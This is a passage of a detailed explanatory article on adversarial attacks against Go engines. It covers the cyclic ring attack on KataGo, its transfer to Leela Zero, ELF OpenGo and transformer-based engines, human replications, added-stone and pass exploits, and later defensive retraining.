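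| Engine | Wins by people using the attack | Verdicts on ring positions |
|---|---|---|
| Leela Zero | Game records published | Wrong in Wu's tests |
| ELF OpenGo | Reported, no records | Wrong in Wu's tests |
| Minigo | None reported | Wrong in Wu's tests |
| SAI | Reported, no records | None reported |
| FineArt | Reported, no records | Wrong in a video |
| Golaxy | None described | Wrong in a video |

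### Pelrine's games against Leela Zero

Kellin Pelrine, the research team's Go expert, learned the attack by studying the adversary's game records, then played it without help from a program. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an online explainer from 2023, puts him at 6 dan when he was an active player and compares that amateur rank to an international master in chess. That is well below a top professional. Wang and colleagues write that even top professionals normally can't beat Leela Zero when it uses 100,000 visits a move.

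Pelrine beat Leela Zero at that setting, playing White. By move 61 he had set up a small group toward the upper right as bait for Leela Zero to surround. At move 95 he could have connected his stones safely, but he chose a riskier move that tried to enclose the ring of black stones around the bait. By move 156 he had enclosed it. Leela Zero could still have saved the ring by capturing one of the white groups outside it, but it didn't detect the danger in time. By move 199 it had lost the ring, and it resigned.

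The game record is better evidence than the result alone. A strong amateur might win a single game against an engine for some unrelated reason, but anyone can use the record to follow how the ring formed and see that the engine left it undefended while it could still be saved.

The team published one game at 100,000 visits and didn't say how many Pelrine had tried. *Human games*, the team's page of game records, also reports that he won six games in a nine-game series against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits. With so few games, his true win rate could be from about 30% to 93%.

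Even so, the series says something about Leela Zero that the adversary's matches couldn't. An attacker's win rate is roughly the product of three probabilities:

win rate = R × M × C

R is the chance that the engine forms a ring and the attacker surrounds it. M is the chance that the engine then misjudges the ring long enough to lose it, and C is the chance that the capture decides the game. None of these can be more than 1, so M must be at least as high as the win rate. The adversary won 6% of its games against Leela Zero, which only shows that M was at least about 6%. For the rings that Pelrine built, the best estimate of the minimum is 67%, and even the bottom of the range is 30%.

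Leela Zero used up to 40,000 visits against the adversary, about ten times as many as in Pelrine's series. This difference probably explains little of the gap, since extra search did little to protect KataGo. But the lower setting does weaken Pelrine's result, because the team checked that Leela Zero was superhuman at 40,000 visits and published no such check at 4,096.

Pelrine's best-known result is his 14 wins in 15 games against JBXKata005, then the strongest bot available on the KGS server. He also beat it after giving it three, five and nine handicap stones. A professional given nine stones would almost never lose to anyone. But JBXKata005 runs a customised version of KataGo, so these games don't show that the attack transfers to a separately trained engine. They are more useful for measuring how well Pelrine plays the attack against an engine known to be vulnerable. In the one game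 he lost, he still captured the ring, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win, so the attack failed only at C.

Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against KataGo and 6 of 9 against Leela Zero, but these results don't establish that Leela Zero resists the attack better. If his chances had been the same against both, a gap at least this large would still appear about 13% of the time. The bots also played under different conditions.

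### Why the attack transfers better in human hands

Pelrine did far better against Leela Zero than the program he had learned from did. This must be partly because he is much better at Go. He can fight for the rest of the board, count liberties accurately and judge how large a capture he needs. These skills raise R and C, though they would not normally be enough to beat Leela Zero.

Pelrine could also adapt to the opponent in front of him, whereas the adversary kept planning for KataGo's replies. A person can change plans after seeing where the engine has played, as Pelrine could at move 95 when he weighed the safe connection against the riskier enclosure.

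The method people learn is also more general than a set of replies to KataGo, because it doesn't depend on one engine's favourite moves. The recipe in *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* begins with a small group that has barely enough room to live inside the opponent's territory. The player lets the engine surround it, loosely encloses the surrounding stones, and starts filling their liberties even if the race looks hopeless. The engine will often play elsewhere. If it doesn't surround the bait in the expected way, the player can start again from dead stones in another area that the engine controls.

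Wu, who has watched both the adversary and human players use the attack, noticed that people are more careful once they are winning. They almost always close off every way for the opponent to recover, including moves the engine shows no sign of considering. Pelrine showed the same caution in a later game against the team's transformer engine. According to *Vision transformer*, the team's page on that engine, he took care to give his surrounding groups plenty of liberties, so that the engine would have to notice the danger early to save its ring.

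This doesn't make people better attackers in general. Wu found most of them much less reliable than the adversary, because they hadn't practised keeping a particular engine from interfering by accident. But he thought that as people improve, what they learn tends to work against other engines too. This is one experienced player's impression, and the only relevant published series against a separately trained engine is Pelrine's nine games.

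### Wins by other players

Wang and colleagues report that other people have reproduced the attack by hand against ELF OpenGo, FineArt, Leela Zero and SAI. They devote one sentence to this and don't name the players or give game records, search settings or the number of failed attempts. Such a list of successes can show that a win is possible, but not how often the attack works.

The value of these reports also depends on the engine. A human win over ELF OpenGo would be the most informative, because ELF OpenGo has the fewest known links to KataGo. The adversary's five wins already make such a report credible. A win over SAI adds less, because SAI shares code, and perhaps some training games, with Leela Zero.

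The report of a human win over FineArt seems to be newer than the team's first public comments about that engine. In February 2023 Tony Wang wrote that the team was still trying to get access to FineArt, and he cited only a video of test positions as evidence. The human win appears in the paper's later published version. Tseng and colleagues also list Golaxy among the engines that the attack works against, but they cite its website rather than a game, and the earlier list includes no human win over it.

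Informal wins over KataGo are easier to check. In the forum thread *Potential rank inflation on OGS or How To Beat KataGo*, one player linked to a win against KataGo at 50 playouts, well below the 128 visits at which the team thought KataGo became stronger than the best humans. Another player got KataGo to give up a large group but still lost. On the Chinese video site Bilibili, someone appears to have beaten several versions of KataGo despite giving it nine handicap stones. These games show that people outside the team could learn the attack, but they don't test whether it transfers to other engines.

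### Ring positions set up by hand

A test position removes most of the difficulty of playing a whole game. The tester places the stones so that the ring is already there, works out whether it can survive, and compares the answer with the engine's evaluation. The engine's style no longer matters, because the tester doesn't have to steer it into the position, and the tester doesn't need to be good enough to finish the game.

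This is also closer to how people use several engines to check a judgment, which is to compare the engines' evaluations of a position. If all the engines rate a dying group as safe, their agreement is misleading even if no opponent could have forced them into that position.

Wu ran Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and Minigo on such positions and looked at their policy and value predictions. He reported in the discussion under *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* that all three misjudged the rings very badly, as KataGo did. The Minigo result is useful because Minigo shares no known weights, games or code with KataGo, and nobody has published a match between Minigo and the adversary.

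Wu's tests are older than the attack. In *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, a forum thread that the user RobertJasiek started, Wu dated them to about 2020 or 2021, when players first noticed the problem with rings. The adversary therefore had no part in choosing the positions, which makes it much less likely that the shared error depends on an odd arrangement of stones that a program had tuned to KataGo's network. But Wu tested rings because he already knew they caused trouble, so his results can't show what share of each engine's errors the others also make.

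His account in that thread is also a little less certain than the other one, since he wrote that he had tested Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo "and I think MiniGo". He was recalling informal checks from years earlier, and he didn't give the number of positions, the engines' numerical estimates or the versions of their networks. Without the number of positions, nobody can calculate how often the engines were wrong together.

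Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo are also harder to test in this way than KataGo. KataGo's ownership prediction shows directly whether it predicts that the ring will survive. The other two only estimate who will win and which moves are good, so a tester has to choose positions in which the ring decides the game. Otherwise, the engine could be wrong about the ring and still right about the winner. The published comparisons in which Wu breaks a ring and the error disappears appear to come from KataGo.

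RobertJasiek objected that Wu was guessing at what happens inside a black box. Wu agreed that he hadn't proved how the networks arrive at their mistake, though he thought his explanation was probably right at a high level. The objection matters for explaining the error, but anyone can observe the wrong evaluations. Two networks could reach the same wrong evaluation in different ways, and their agreement would be just as misleading.

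Anyone could now repeat the tests more carefully. Wu has posted a set of ring positions for download in *Potential rank inflation on OGS or How To Beat KataGo* and invited people to try them on KataGo or other engines. In the examples he plotted there, the ring should live, and a correct engine would give the ring's owner at least a 90% chance of winning. With a standard like this, testers could report how many positions each engine gets wrong and how many they all get wrong. Nobody appears to have published such results for Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo or Minigo.

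### From a wrong verdict to a lost game

Players knew that Go engines misjudged some ring-shaped groups for a year or more before anyone published a way to use the error to beat strong engines consistently. Wu wrote, in a post quoted in the thread *Ars Technica article about go*, that the error was already known in bots like these. The new development was a program automated to play for such groups. Making the attack reliable took a long training run.

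An engine searches before choosing a move instead of playing directly from its network's first evaluation. Wu looked at network predictions, which a long search can sometimes correct, as it did in most of the lost KataGo positions that Pelrine examined. We therefore can't infer from a wrong prediction by Minigo's network what Minigo would play after a long search.

A wrong evaluation does harm only when it changes a move that matters. Wu recommends thinking of the problem as a consistent misevaluation instead of a weakness. An engine that overrates a ring will act as if the ring were safe, whoever owns it, so it may fail to defend its own ring or miss a chance to kill its opponent's. But the mistake does no harm if the ring needs no immediate defence or if the engine chooses the saving move for some other reason.

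### What is known about Golaxy and FineArt

The evidence on test positions for Golaxy and FineArt, the two closed Chinese engines, comes from a Bilibili video. In the same 2023 discussion, Tony Wang cited the video as showing ring positions that both engines and KataGo misjudged. He added that the team hadn't confirmed this itself, and that misjudged positions didn't prove that anyone could carry out the attack from an empty board. He still thought both engines looked vulnerable, because Leela Zero had the same problem and Pelrine had beaten it.

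That is a reasonable inference for early 2023, but the video is weak evidence of how often the engines go wrong, because someone making a video about a flaw has good reason to show the positions where it appears and leave out the rest. Wang's description also doesn't give the engines' versions or how much they searched.

No one appears to have published tests of Golaxy, FineArt, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo or Minigo on ring positions in 2025 or 2026. This matters little for the last three, which are open engines, because their old networks are fixed and a tester can still run them. Golaxy and FineArt may have changed. KataGo's developers added ring positions to its training, and the developers of these two engines could have done the same without telling anyone.

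## Other weaknesses found in more than one engine

Researchers have found at least two other kinds of mistake in more than one engine, which makes it less likely that the misjudged rings are just one odd shape that every engine happened to neglect. In one, adding a few pointless stones changes an engine's evaluation of a position. In the other, the engine passes when passing loses the game.

### Stones that should make no difference

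Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, took positions from real games and added one or two stones where they couldn't affect the result. In a position from one of AlphaGo Zero's self-play games, KataGo at 50 visits correctly chose a move that killed a group of white stones. When the researchers added two pointless stones elsewhere, KataGo instead rescued four of its own stones and let the more valuable white group live, which amateurs could see was a mistake.

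The team attacked KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and CGI, an engine from a Taiwanese group that included two of the researchers. The researchers used KataGo with 800 visits a move as the referee. An added stone counted as meaningless if it lay in an area that clearly belonged to one player and changed the referee's estimate of the winning chances by at most 0.1 compared with a pass.

Let v be the attacked engine's estimate of the chance of winning and V the referee's, with s the original position and s′ the same position with the extra stones. An attack on the value network succeeded if

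|v(s) − V(s)| ≤ 0.15 and |v(s′) − V(s′)| ≥ η

with η set at 0.5 or 0.7. In other words, the engine had to be roughly right before the change and badly wrong after it. An attack on the policy network succeeded if the engine's preferred move cost at most 0.15 in the original position but at least η in the altered one, by the referee's estimates. The original move also had to remain good in the altered position, and the new move had to be bad in the original one. Otherwise the added stones might really have changed which move was best.

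With up to two added stones and no search by the attacked engine, the attacks succeeded in these shares of games:

| Engine | Value, η = 0.5 | Value, η = 0.7 | Policy, η = 0.5 | Policy, η = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo | 100% | 94% | 92% | 82% |
| Leela Zero | 98% | 84% | 97% | 93% |
| ELF OpenGo | 100% | 87% | 97% | 88% |
| CGI | 100% | 100% | 96% | 89% |

These are the percentages of games in which the attack found at least one failure. The team searched 99 games, with an average of about 600,000 altered positions to choose from in each. An engine could judge almost all of a game's positions correctly, and the game would still count as a success for the attack. So a program can find a failure in nearly any game, but these rates don't measure how often an engine would fail in ordinary use.

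The games ranged from AlphaGo Zero's self-play to televised matches between professionals, and a further set of amateur games gave similar results. Unlike the cyclic attack, this method doesn't need to start from a strange game.

### Do the same positions fool every engine?

All four engines failed in nearly every game, but they may have failed on different positions. If only Leela Zero misjudges a position, someone who also consults ELF OpenGo will see the two engines disagree and know that something is wrong. The comparison misses the error only when both engines misjudge the same position in the same way.

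Lan and colleagues don't report a test of this in the main paper or its appendices. They print examples of successful attacks, each labelled with the one engine it fooled.

Their figures suggest indirectly that the four engines did not all fail on exactly the same positions. The attacking program worked backwards through each game from the final position and stopped at its first success, so if the failures had been identical, it should have stopped at the same places for each engine. But in the easier of the two value tests, it needed an average of 40 evaluations by the attacked network for CGI, 6,152 for KataGo, 11,108 for ELF OpenGo and 37,533 for Leela Zero. In at least some games, then, the program must have continued past the position that fooled CGI because it did not fool the others there.

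This doesn't establish how much the errors overlap. A few difficult games can dominate an average, and the program skipped positions that an engine misjudged before any stones were added, so it didn't always try the same positions on each engine. Still, the differences are large enough to show that the near-identical success rates in the table don't mean near-identical mistakes.

The direct test would be to run the other three engines on every position that fooled one of them, and count how many positions fooled two, three or all four. This would be easy because the team has published its code, and the most demanding step, finding the positions, needs to be done only once.

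### The referee can make the same mistake

The study relies on KataGo as the referee for every success, although KataGo is also one of the engines under attack. A search of 800 visits makes KataGo much stronger than its network alone, but the search relies on that same network. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that the added stones could cause the referee to make the same elementary mistake.

They therefore gave it a hint. They took the referee's best move in the original position, a*, and made the referee evaluate the altered position after that move. It then used the higher of its two estimates:

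V(s′) = max(V(s′), 1 − V(s′ after a*))

The subtraction is there because the opponent is to move after a*, so the second estimate is from the opponent's side.

The hint works when the referee has missed a good move. But taking the maximum can only raise the estimate for the player to move, so the hint can't correct an estimate that is already too high, for instance because the referee evaluates a doomed group as safe.

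The method can find positions where an engine disagrees with the referee, KataGo's search, but it misses positions where both are wrong in the same way. Those shared errors are what make agreement between engines misleading. For example, if ELF OpenGo and the referee both evaluate a dying ring as alive, their estimates agree and the study records no error.

It also treats KataGo differently from the other three. KataGo's network can fail the test only where its own longer search, helped by the hint, gets the answer right, while the other networks can fail wherever they differ enough from KataGo. Ranking the engines by their success rates is therefore risky, though KataGo's policy network appeared to be the hardest to fool.

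As a partial check, three amateur players, ranked from 2 kyu to 5 dan, reviewed 100 randomly chosen examples. They quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90% of them, and accepted the rest after more thought and discussion. Given the original position and the engine's original move for comparison, they also recognised all the bad moves by networks playing without search, but only 70% of those by engines that searched.

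Lan and colleagues attribute the difference to looking ahead, which helps an engine avoid obvious mistakes and leaves only subtler ones. That is plausible, but the amateurs couldn't settle the remaining 30% of cases, and some of those could be mistakes by the referee.

### Search and the record of recent moves

The team tested the effect of search only on KataGo, using 19 of the games and setting η to 0.5. Attacks on KataGo's choice of move, with up to two added stones, succeeded in all 19 games at up to 25 visits and in 13 at 50 visits. Attacks on its estimate of the winner succeeded in all 19 games without search and in 11 at 50 visits. With only one added stone, attacks on its choice of move succeeded in 16 games without search and in four at 50 visits.

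Fifty visits is below the 128 or so at which Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo overtakes the best humans, so the added-stone study has no result at a setting they would call superhuman. It has no result at all for the other three engines with search. The cyclic attack, by contrast, still won most of its games at ten million visits.

Wang and colleagues also object that the altered positions are unrealistic. An engine's network receives the recent moves as well as the stones on the board, and the added stones appear as the latest moves. When two stones are added, one of them appears as a pointless move that KataGo itself just chose to play. An opponent who could force KataGo to play a particular move would have easier ways to win, such as making it resign.

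Lan and colleagues found that the engines relied heavily on the last move. They averaged KataGo's normal policy with the policy it produced when they rearranged the record so that different moves appeared to be the latest. Against KataGo without search, this cut the attack's success rate from 84% to 58% for one added stone and from 100% to 89% for two. Part of the weakness therefore comes from how the network uses the move record rather than from how it evaluates the stones. Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo also receive recent positions as input, so they could have the same problem without sharing any particular error about Go.

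### Passing into a loss

The pass attack on KataGo also had a precedent. In *Approximate Exploitability* (2020), Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues at DeepMind trained adversaries to measure how badly a game-playing program can do against an opponent that has learned to beat it. One of their victims was a version of AlphaZero they had trained themselves. In Go, the adversary learned to beat it at every search setting they tried, although the exploit took longer to find when AlphaZero searched more. In chess, the same method beat an early version but found no exploit in later ones.

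The Go adversary kept playing until the board was almost full, and then both players passed. AlphaZero had predicted throughout the game that it would win, but it lost under the computer's scoring. Human players would have removed the adversary's dead stones and given AlphaZero the win.

Timbers and colleagues traced the mistake through the search. AlphaZero's policy network gave passing such a low probability that the search hardly explored it until the very end. When the search reached it, the value network rated the result a certain win. In one case, further search lowered that estimate to 0.23, but passing had already collected so many visits that AlphaZero chose it anyway. The team's best guess was that AlphaZero had encountered boards like this only at the start of its training and had since lost the ability to predict their outcomes.

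KataGo passed much earlier, with large parts of the board still open. Wang and colleagues examined 250 games between their pass adversary and KataGo without search. KataGo passed and lost in 247 of them, and won the three in which it didn't pass. After its last move, it always estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%. On average it predicted a win by 134.5 points, although one more pass would have ended the game with KataGo losing by about 86.

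Wang and colleagues suspect that KataGo lost because such games were too unlike its self-play. KataGo is unlikely to have been scoring the board as people do, because they had switched off the optional features that help it play under human conventions, and it lost under rules that had been part of its training. A neural network can learn to judge these positions, since the adversary's much smaller network predicted the results almost perfectly.

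A KataGo network from about a quarter of the way through training also passed too early. Playing without search, it lost every game to a script that made random moves and answered a pass with a pass whenever that would win. Once the team stopped the network from passing too early, it no longer lost to the script. The pass adversary could also no longer exploit the latest network when that network searched with 32 or more visits.

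### One exploit or two?

Gleave and his colleagues saw the DeepMind result as a second, distinct exploit and as strong evidence that AlphaZero-style training is itself vulnerable. When a reader asked how they knew it was distinct, Gleave pointed to an example in an earlier version of the DeepMind paper, where the final board didn't look like one on which a player had captured a large ring. He added that the comparison was difficult without the moves that led to that position.

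The same reader replied that the earlier version's description sounded very much like the pass attack. Perhaps the DeepMind team would also have found the cyclic attack if it had first fixed the passing mistake, as Gleave's team did when it patched its copy of KataGo.

These two views are compatible, because Gleave compared the DeepMind exploit with the cyclic attack, while the reply compared it with the pass attack. The exploit closely resembles the pass attack. In both, the engine passes when it predicts an almost certain win, then loses because the mechanical scoring leaves the opponent's dead stones on the board. They differ in how the engine comes to pass, since AlphaZero avoided passing for most of the game and then passed when the board was nearly full.

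The resemblance between the two exploits matters more here than the difference, because it suggests that separate training runs can leave engines with the same weakness. If the exploits were unrelated, they would show that each engine has some weakness, but each might still be able to catch the other's mistakes.

Differences between versions of the DeepMind paper complicate this comparison. The 2020 version describes the end-of-game exploit and uses an AlphaZero trained on 350,000 batches of positions. Wang and colleagues cite a 2022 version in which the adversary won 90% of its games when AlphaZero played without search and 65% when AlphaZero used 800 visits. They identify that victim as the closed AlphaZero replica described earlier, and DeepMind told them that it had trained for the full 800,000 steps. They estimate that it played somewhere between the level of the world's top 300 and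 slightly superhuman.

The later win rates may therefore have been measured against a different victim from the one in the earlier description, and the later adversary may have won in another way. Gleave wished the paper had included complete games from the latest attack, which would have settled this.

Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, unlike the replica, are available to outside testers, but Wang and colleagues used only the cyclic adversary in their transfer matches. Testing the pass attack on Leela Zero would be particularly useful because that engine trained under similar mechanical scoring rules, so any mistake would count against it under its training rules.

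### Ladders, the flying dagger and the gift attack

Many earlier neural-network engines misread ladders, in which one player chases a group diagonally across the board, leaving it one liberty after each move. A single stone on the far side can decide whether the group escapes. Engines also struggled with the flying dagger, a complicated corner opening. KataGo later trained on it using positions from outside its self-play games. KataGo's network also receives an input that marks stones the opponent can capture in a ladder, and Wang and colleagues credit changes like this with protecting KataGo from some of the earlier engines' known weaknesses.

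The flying dagger is weaker evidence of a common flaw than ladders are, because it is hard for people too, and strong players of any kind may fail on it for that reason alone. Lan and colleagues similarly distinguish positions whose best move is a brilliant one that most humans would also miss from positions where an amateur can see the engine's mistake. Beginners are routinely taught ladders, so difficulty alone doesn't explain why superhuman engines misread them.

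The attack without rings described earlier, which Tseng and colleagues call the gift attack, exploits a serious error so far known only in KataGo. The older KataGo networks that share the error come from the same continuing training run, so they don't count as separate engines. Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo might share the error or might judge the positions correctly. If they judge them correctly, checking KataGo's verdict against either engine would have caught the mistake.

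## Engines with a different architecture or further training

As far as outsiders know, all the separately trained engines discussed so far used convolutional networks. Researchers have since built engines with other types of network and trained KataGo networks against the attack. Engines still misjudged rings after each of these changes, though some changes made the error less common.

### An engine with a vision transformer

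Wu had suggested that convolutional networks might learn a local way of judging groups that fails on large rings, because information moves only a short distance across the board in each layer. A vision transformer, a type of network developed for images, divides its input into small square patches. In every layer, each patch can take in information from any other patch, however far away, and the network learns how much weight to give each one.

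Tseng and colleagues built a Go engine around a transformer network. They padded the 19×19 board to 20×20, divided it into 100 patches of four points each, and passed these through 16 transformer layers. They trained the engine only on games that their own transformer networks had played against themselves. Other researchers had trained transformers on games played by people or convolutional engines, and those transformers could have learned the mistake from the games.

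With an efficient setup, the training would have taken 563 days of computing on a V100 graphics processor, less than 4% of what KataGo's training took. It took 1,247 days because the team used a slow number format. At 32,768 visits a move, the team estimated the engine's rating at 3863, just below the highest rating any human had reached. At 65,536 visits, the estimate was 3974. The engine also won two of three games against professionals.

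The original adversary won 2.5% of its games against the transformer engine at 512 visits, close to its 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. But the transformer engine was playing well below top human level, so it may simply have been weak enough to lose occasionally to a novice.

The ratings suggest that a 17-kyu player would not score 2.5% against the engine at 512 visits through ordinary play. Doubling the search from 32,768 to 65,536 visits added 111 points. If each of the six doublings between 512 and 32,768 added at least as much, the engine's rating at 512 visits was at most about 3,200. A score of 2.5% corresponds to a gap of 636 points, so an ordinary player with that score would be rated at most about 2,560. Even if the real figure were several hundred points lower, it would still be far above a 17-kyu player's rating.

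Tseng and colleagues then retrained the adversary against the transformer engine for another 409 GPU-days, with the engine using at most 2,048 visits. The retrained adversary won 78% of its games against the engine at 65,536 visits, at which the engine should be slightly superhuman.

The adversary won by attacking large rings of the engine's stones around the centre of crowded boards. In one game on *Adversarial policies in Go*, the engine completed its ring at move 248 and captured the bait inside it seven moves later. That capture would normally save the ring, but the adversary moved back into the empty space and built a second group there. By move 283 the engine could no longer save the ring.

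### What the transformer experiment isolates

The team also set up a ring by hand on an 11×11 board. Black was winning, but over ten trials at 512 visits the engine gave White an average winning chance of 79.9%. When the researchers swapped one stone to break the ring, the engine correctly gave White only 1.7%. This large change is good evidence that the ring itself caused the mistake. More search reduced the error in the original position, where the engine gave White 6.5% at 2,048 visits.

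The retrained adversary also beat the engine on 13×13, which is evidence against the objection that 16 layers may be too few to analyse a whole board. If depth were the problem, the engine should do much better on small boards, where there is less to connect. Tseng and colleagues don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would judge rings correctly.

The engine's short training doesn't explain the result either. Its vulnerability to both adversaries appeared early and showed no sign of decreasing as it improved. An early network can also escape the attack by accident, as the beginner-like KataGo network described earlier seemed to do, so a rising loss rate doesn't necessarily mean that the engine's judgment of rings was getting worse.

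For comparison, the team trained a small convolutional engine in much the same way. The adversary retrained against the transformer also beat this engine easily, so the weakness it exploited wasn't unique to transformers. The two engines shared neither weights nor training games. But the adversary had first been trained to beat KataGo, and that training may have helped it against another convolutional network.

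The convolutional engine became vulnerable to the original adversary at a lower playing strength than the transformer did. Tseng and colleagues take this as a sign that transformers may be slightly more robust. The experiment shows that an engine can make the mistake without a convolutional network, but the type of network may still make a difference.

The transformer engine still used KataGo's search code, its precomputed facts about the board and its output layers, and it learned from self-play towards the same kinds of targets. It therefore allows a more controlled comparison with KataGo than Leela Zero or ELF OpenGo does, but it is also less independent of KataGo than they are.

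The transformer engine also lost one of the professional games after going wrong in the flying dagger, a corner opening that KataGo used to misplay until its developers corrected the weakness with outside positions. The transformer team had no access to those positions. One game is little evidence, but the engine hadn't learned this mistake from KataGo's games.

### Mixing the two types of network

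Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, got a more encouraging result by alternating convolutional and transformer blocks. They compared their network, ResTNet, which had seven convolutional blocks and three transformer blocks, with a network of ten convolutional blocks. Both learned from a million games between strong amateurs on the Go server Tygem, without any self-play.

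The researchers tested the networks on 24 games in which the original adversary had led KataGo into forming a ring. They added an output that predicts who will own each point, from −1 for White to 1 for Black, and compared its predictions with the true owners near the end of the game. They scored the predictions by mean squared error, the average squared difference between prediction and truth. A fully confident wrong prediction scores 4, and a prediction of 0, meaning complete uncertainty, scores 1.

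ResTNet's average error was 1.07, much lower than the convolutional network's 2.58, but a network that output 0 every time would have had an average error of 1. ResTNet was nearly perfect on a few of the rings and wrong with high confidence on others. Its error was above 1 in 11 of the 24 games, compared with 20 for the convolutional network.

Ju and colleagues also had both networks play the adversary from 24 positions in which the ring had already formed, with 30 games from each position. The adversary succeeded in 70.44% of these games against the convolutional network and 23.91% against ResTNet. ResTNet did better from every position, though it lost between none and half of its 30 games, depending on the position.

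Because the ring was already in place, these rates are a better guide to how the networks handle rings than win rates from an empty board would be. But both networks were far weaker than full-strength KataGo. In ordinary games against four small, early KataGo networks, the convolutional network won 53.6% and ResTNet won 60.9%.

The adversary was also the original one, which had not been retrained against ResTNet. An engine's worst-case loss rate is the highest win rate that any adversary could be trained to achieve against it, so a match with one adversary gives only a lower bound. That bound can be very loose when the adversary has specialised in beating another engine. The transformer engine lost 2.5% of its games before the adversary was retrained and 78% afterwards, despite using 128 times as much search.

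ResTNet's 23.91% is therefore good evidence that it handles this set of rings better than the convolutional network, but weak evidence of how it would do against an attacker that had studied it. The convolutional network's 70.44% is also informative because that network learned only from human games and still made the mistake.

### KataGo's own training against the attack

KataGo's developers kept the convolutional network and trained it on more positions with rings. From December 2022, 0.08% of its self-play games started from hand-written positions based on the attack. After players reported other ring shapes that KataGo misjudged, the developers raised that share to a few tenths of a percent.

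The original adversary soon stopped winning. Researchers responded by training new versions, each against one of the updated networks:

| KataGo network | Training with ring positions | New adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | None | 97% |
| May 2023 | 5 months | 47% |
| December 2023 | 1 year | 65% |
| May 2024 | 1.4 years | 75% |

The rise after May 2023 doesn't show that KataGo got worse at judging rings. The adversaries trained for different lengths of time, and the attack each one finds depends heavily on chance. KataGo's network design also changed during 2023.

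The developers could stop a particular attack quickly. In February 2024 they added positions from the two adversaries that had beaten the December 2023 network to the training data. One adversary used rings, and its win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65% against the December network to 3% against the May 2024 network. The other used the gift attack, and its win rate at 512 visits fell from 91% to zero in 200 games.

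Tseng and colleagues then trained the adversary from May 2023 against the May 2024 network for 293 GPU-days. It learned to make KataGo form a larger, oblong ring, and won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. Another ring attack won 3% of its games against the same network at 4,096 visits.

Pelrine copied both ring attacks by hand against the December 2023 network. He needed more than 20 attempts to win with the older attack, with the network at 512 visits. He won on his third attempt with the larger ring, with the network at 4,096 visits.

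The gift attack depends on the superko rule, which forbids a move that recreates an earlier board position. KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, as if it could then capture one back, but superko forbids the recapture and a dead group comes back to life. Wu reported in the discussion under *Beyond the Board*, the team's summary of this research, that KataGo's predictions in these positions didn't change when he changed the superko rule. He guessed that the network had overgeneralised, because the shape is usually harmless in real games. Search corrects this mistake more easily than a misjudged ring because the consequence is only two or three moves away.

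In *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an edited interview from Go Magic, Wu gives a more favourable account of ordinary ring positions. He says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of positions it used to get wrong, but that the underlying problem is "still unsolved". This is compatible with the adversary's 56%, because an adversary learns to reach the positions that KataGo still misjudges.

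Many such positions exist, because rings differ in size, in whether they contain an eye, in whether the group inside is alive, and in how many liberties each group has. Wu thinks each adversary finds one or two of the flaws somewhat arbitrarily and exploits them without discovering the rest.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Tseng and colleagues also tried to train a network against successive attacks until none were left. They started with the June 2022 KataGo network and trained it against the original adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved network, and repeated the process for nine rounds. In each defensive phase, the network played 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, to preserve its general strength.

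With 256 visits, each new network soon won more than 95% of its games against the adversary it was training on. But the ninth adversary, trained against the final network at no more than 512 visits, still won 59% of games when that network used 4,096 visits and 42% when it used 65,536. The final network was clearly superhuman in ordinary play, with an estimated rating of 5017 points at 4,096 visits.

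The nine phases spent finding attacks took 5,114 GPU-days, about 18 times as much as the defensive phases. Some adversaries may have stopped improving before they found the best attack available, which would have given the next network less to learn from.

The team trained two more adversaries against the final network to test it against an attacker that hadn't followed the nine rounds. One started from an early checkpoint of the original adversary, before it had discovered ring attacks. It found a ring attack anyway, and won 81% of games at 512 visits but 4% at 4,096. The other started from the finished original adversary and won 91% and 5% at the same visit counts. More training might have improved these attacks, but the results give some evidence that the nine rounds made the network harder to beat when it searches deeply.

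All nine adversaries used rings, with different groups inside them. People find the differences minor, and anyone who knows how to stop one of these attacks can almost certainly stop the others. The networks, however, had to learn the variations largely one at a time.

### Which adversaries beat which networks

The team played the adversaries against networks from every round and against several other victims. The clear pattern within the nine rounds is that an adversary that beats one network also beats the earlier ones, while each network with at least 16 visits usually beats all the earlier adversaries.

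This is unsurprising for the defenders, because their training data still included games from previous rounds. The adversaries lost their old data during each new round, yet their new attacks still worked on the older networks. Training against new rings therefore seems to have removed some errors without introducing new ones, at least among the errors the adversaries could find.

The most useful comparison is between the final network from the nine rounds and KataGo's December 2023 network. Both come from the same KataGo training run, but two groups then trained them against rings in different ways. Attacks transferred between them very unevenly:

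| Adversary's training target | Network tested | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Final network, ninth adversary | KataGo, December 2023 | 66% at 256 visits, 36% at 4,096 |
| Final network, adversary started from the early checkpoint | KataGo, December 2023 | 4% at 256 visits |
| KataGo, December 2023, ring attack | Final network | 5% |
| KataGo, December 2023, gift attack | KataGo, June 2022, and the transformer engine | 0% at 4 visits |

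The ninth adversary's results show that two separate efforts to correct the same flaw left some of the same errors. But testing only the ring attack trained against the December network would have shown a 5% win rate, which might have suggested that the two networks shared few errors.

Similarly, the zero for the gift attack doesn't show that the transformer engine would judge positions from the attack's games correctly. Wu found that older KataGo networks misjudged positions from those games.

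We can't use these networks to estimate how often separately trained engines make the same mistakes, because the KataGo networks share a common ancestor. The adversaries are related too, since each started from some version of the original adversary. An adversary trained from scratch might have found errors that none of these attacks exploit.

### KataGo's transformers in 2026

KataGo has since moved to transformers. Version 1.16.5 included experimental code for training them, but the engine couldn't yet run the resulting networks, according to KataGo's *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS*. Version 1.17.0, released on July 29, 2026, was the first official release to support them. KataGo's training site described the new networks as stronger and more efficient than all earlier ones, and a transformer now leads the site's ratings. In September the developers reported that training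 problems were probably still holding the transformers back.

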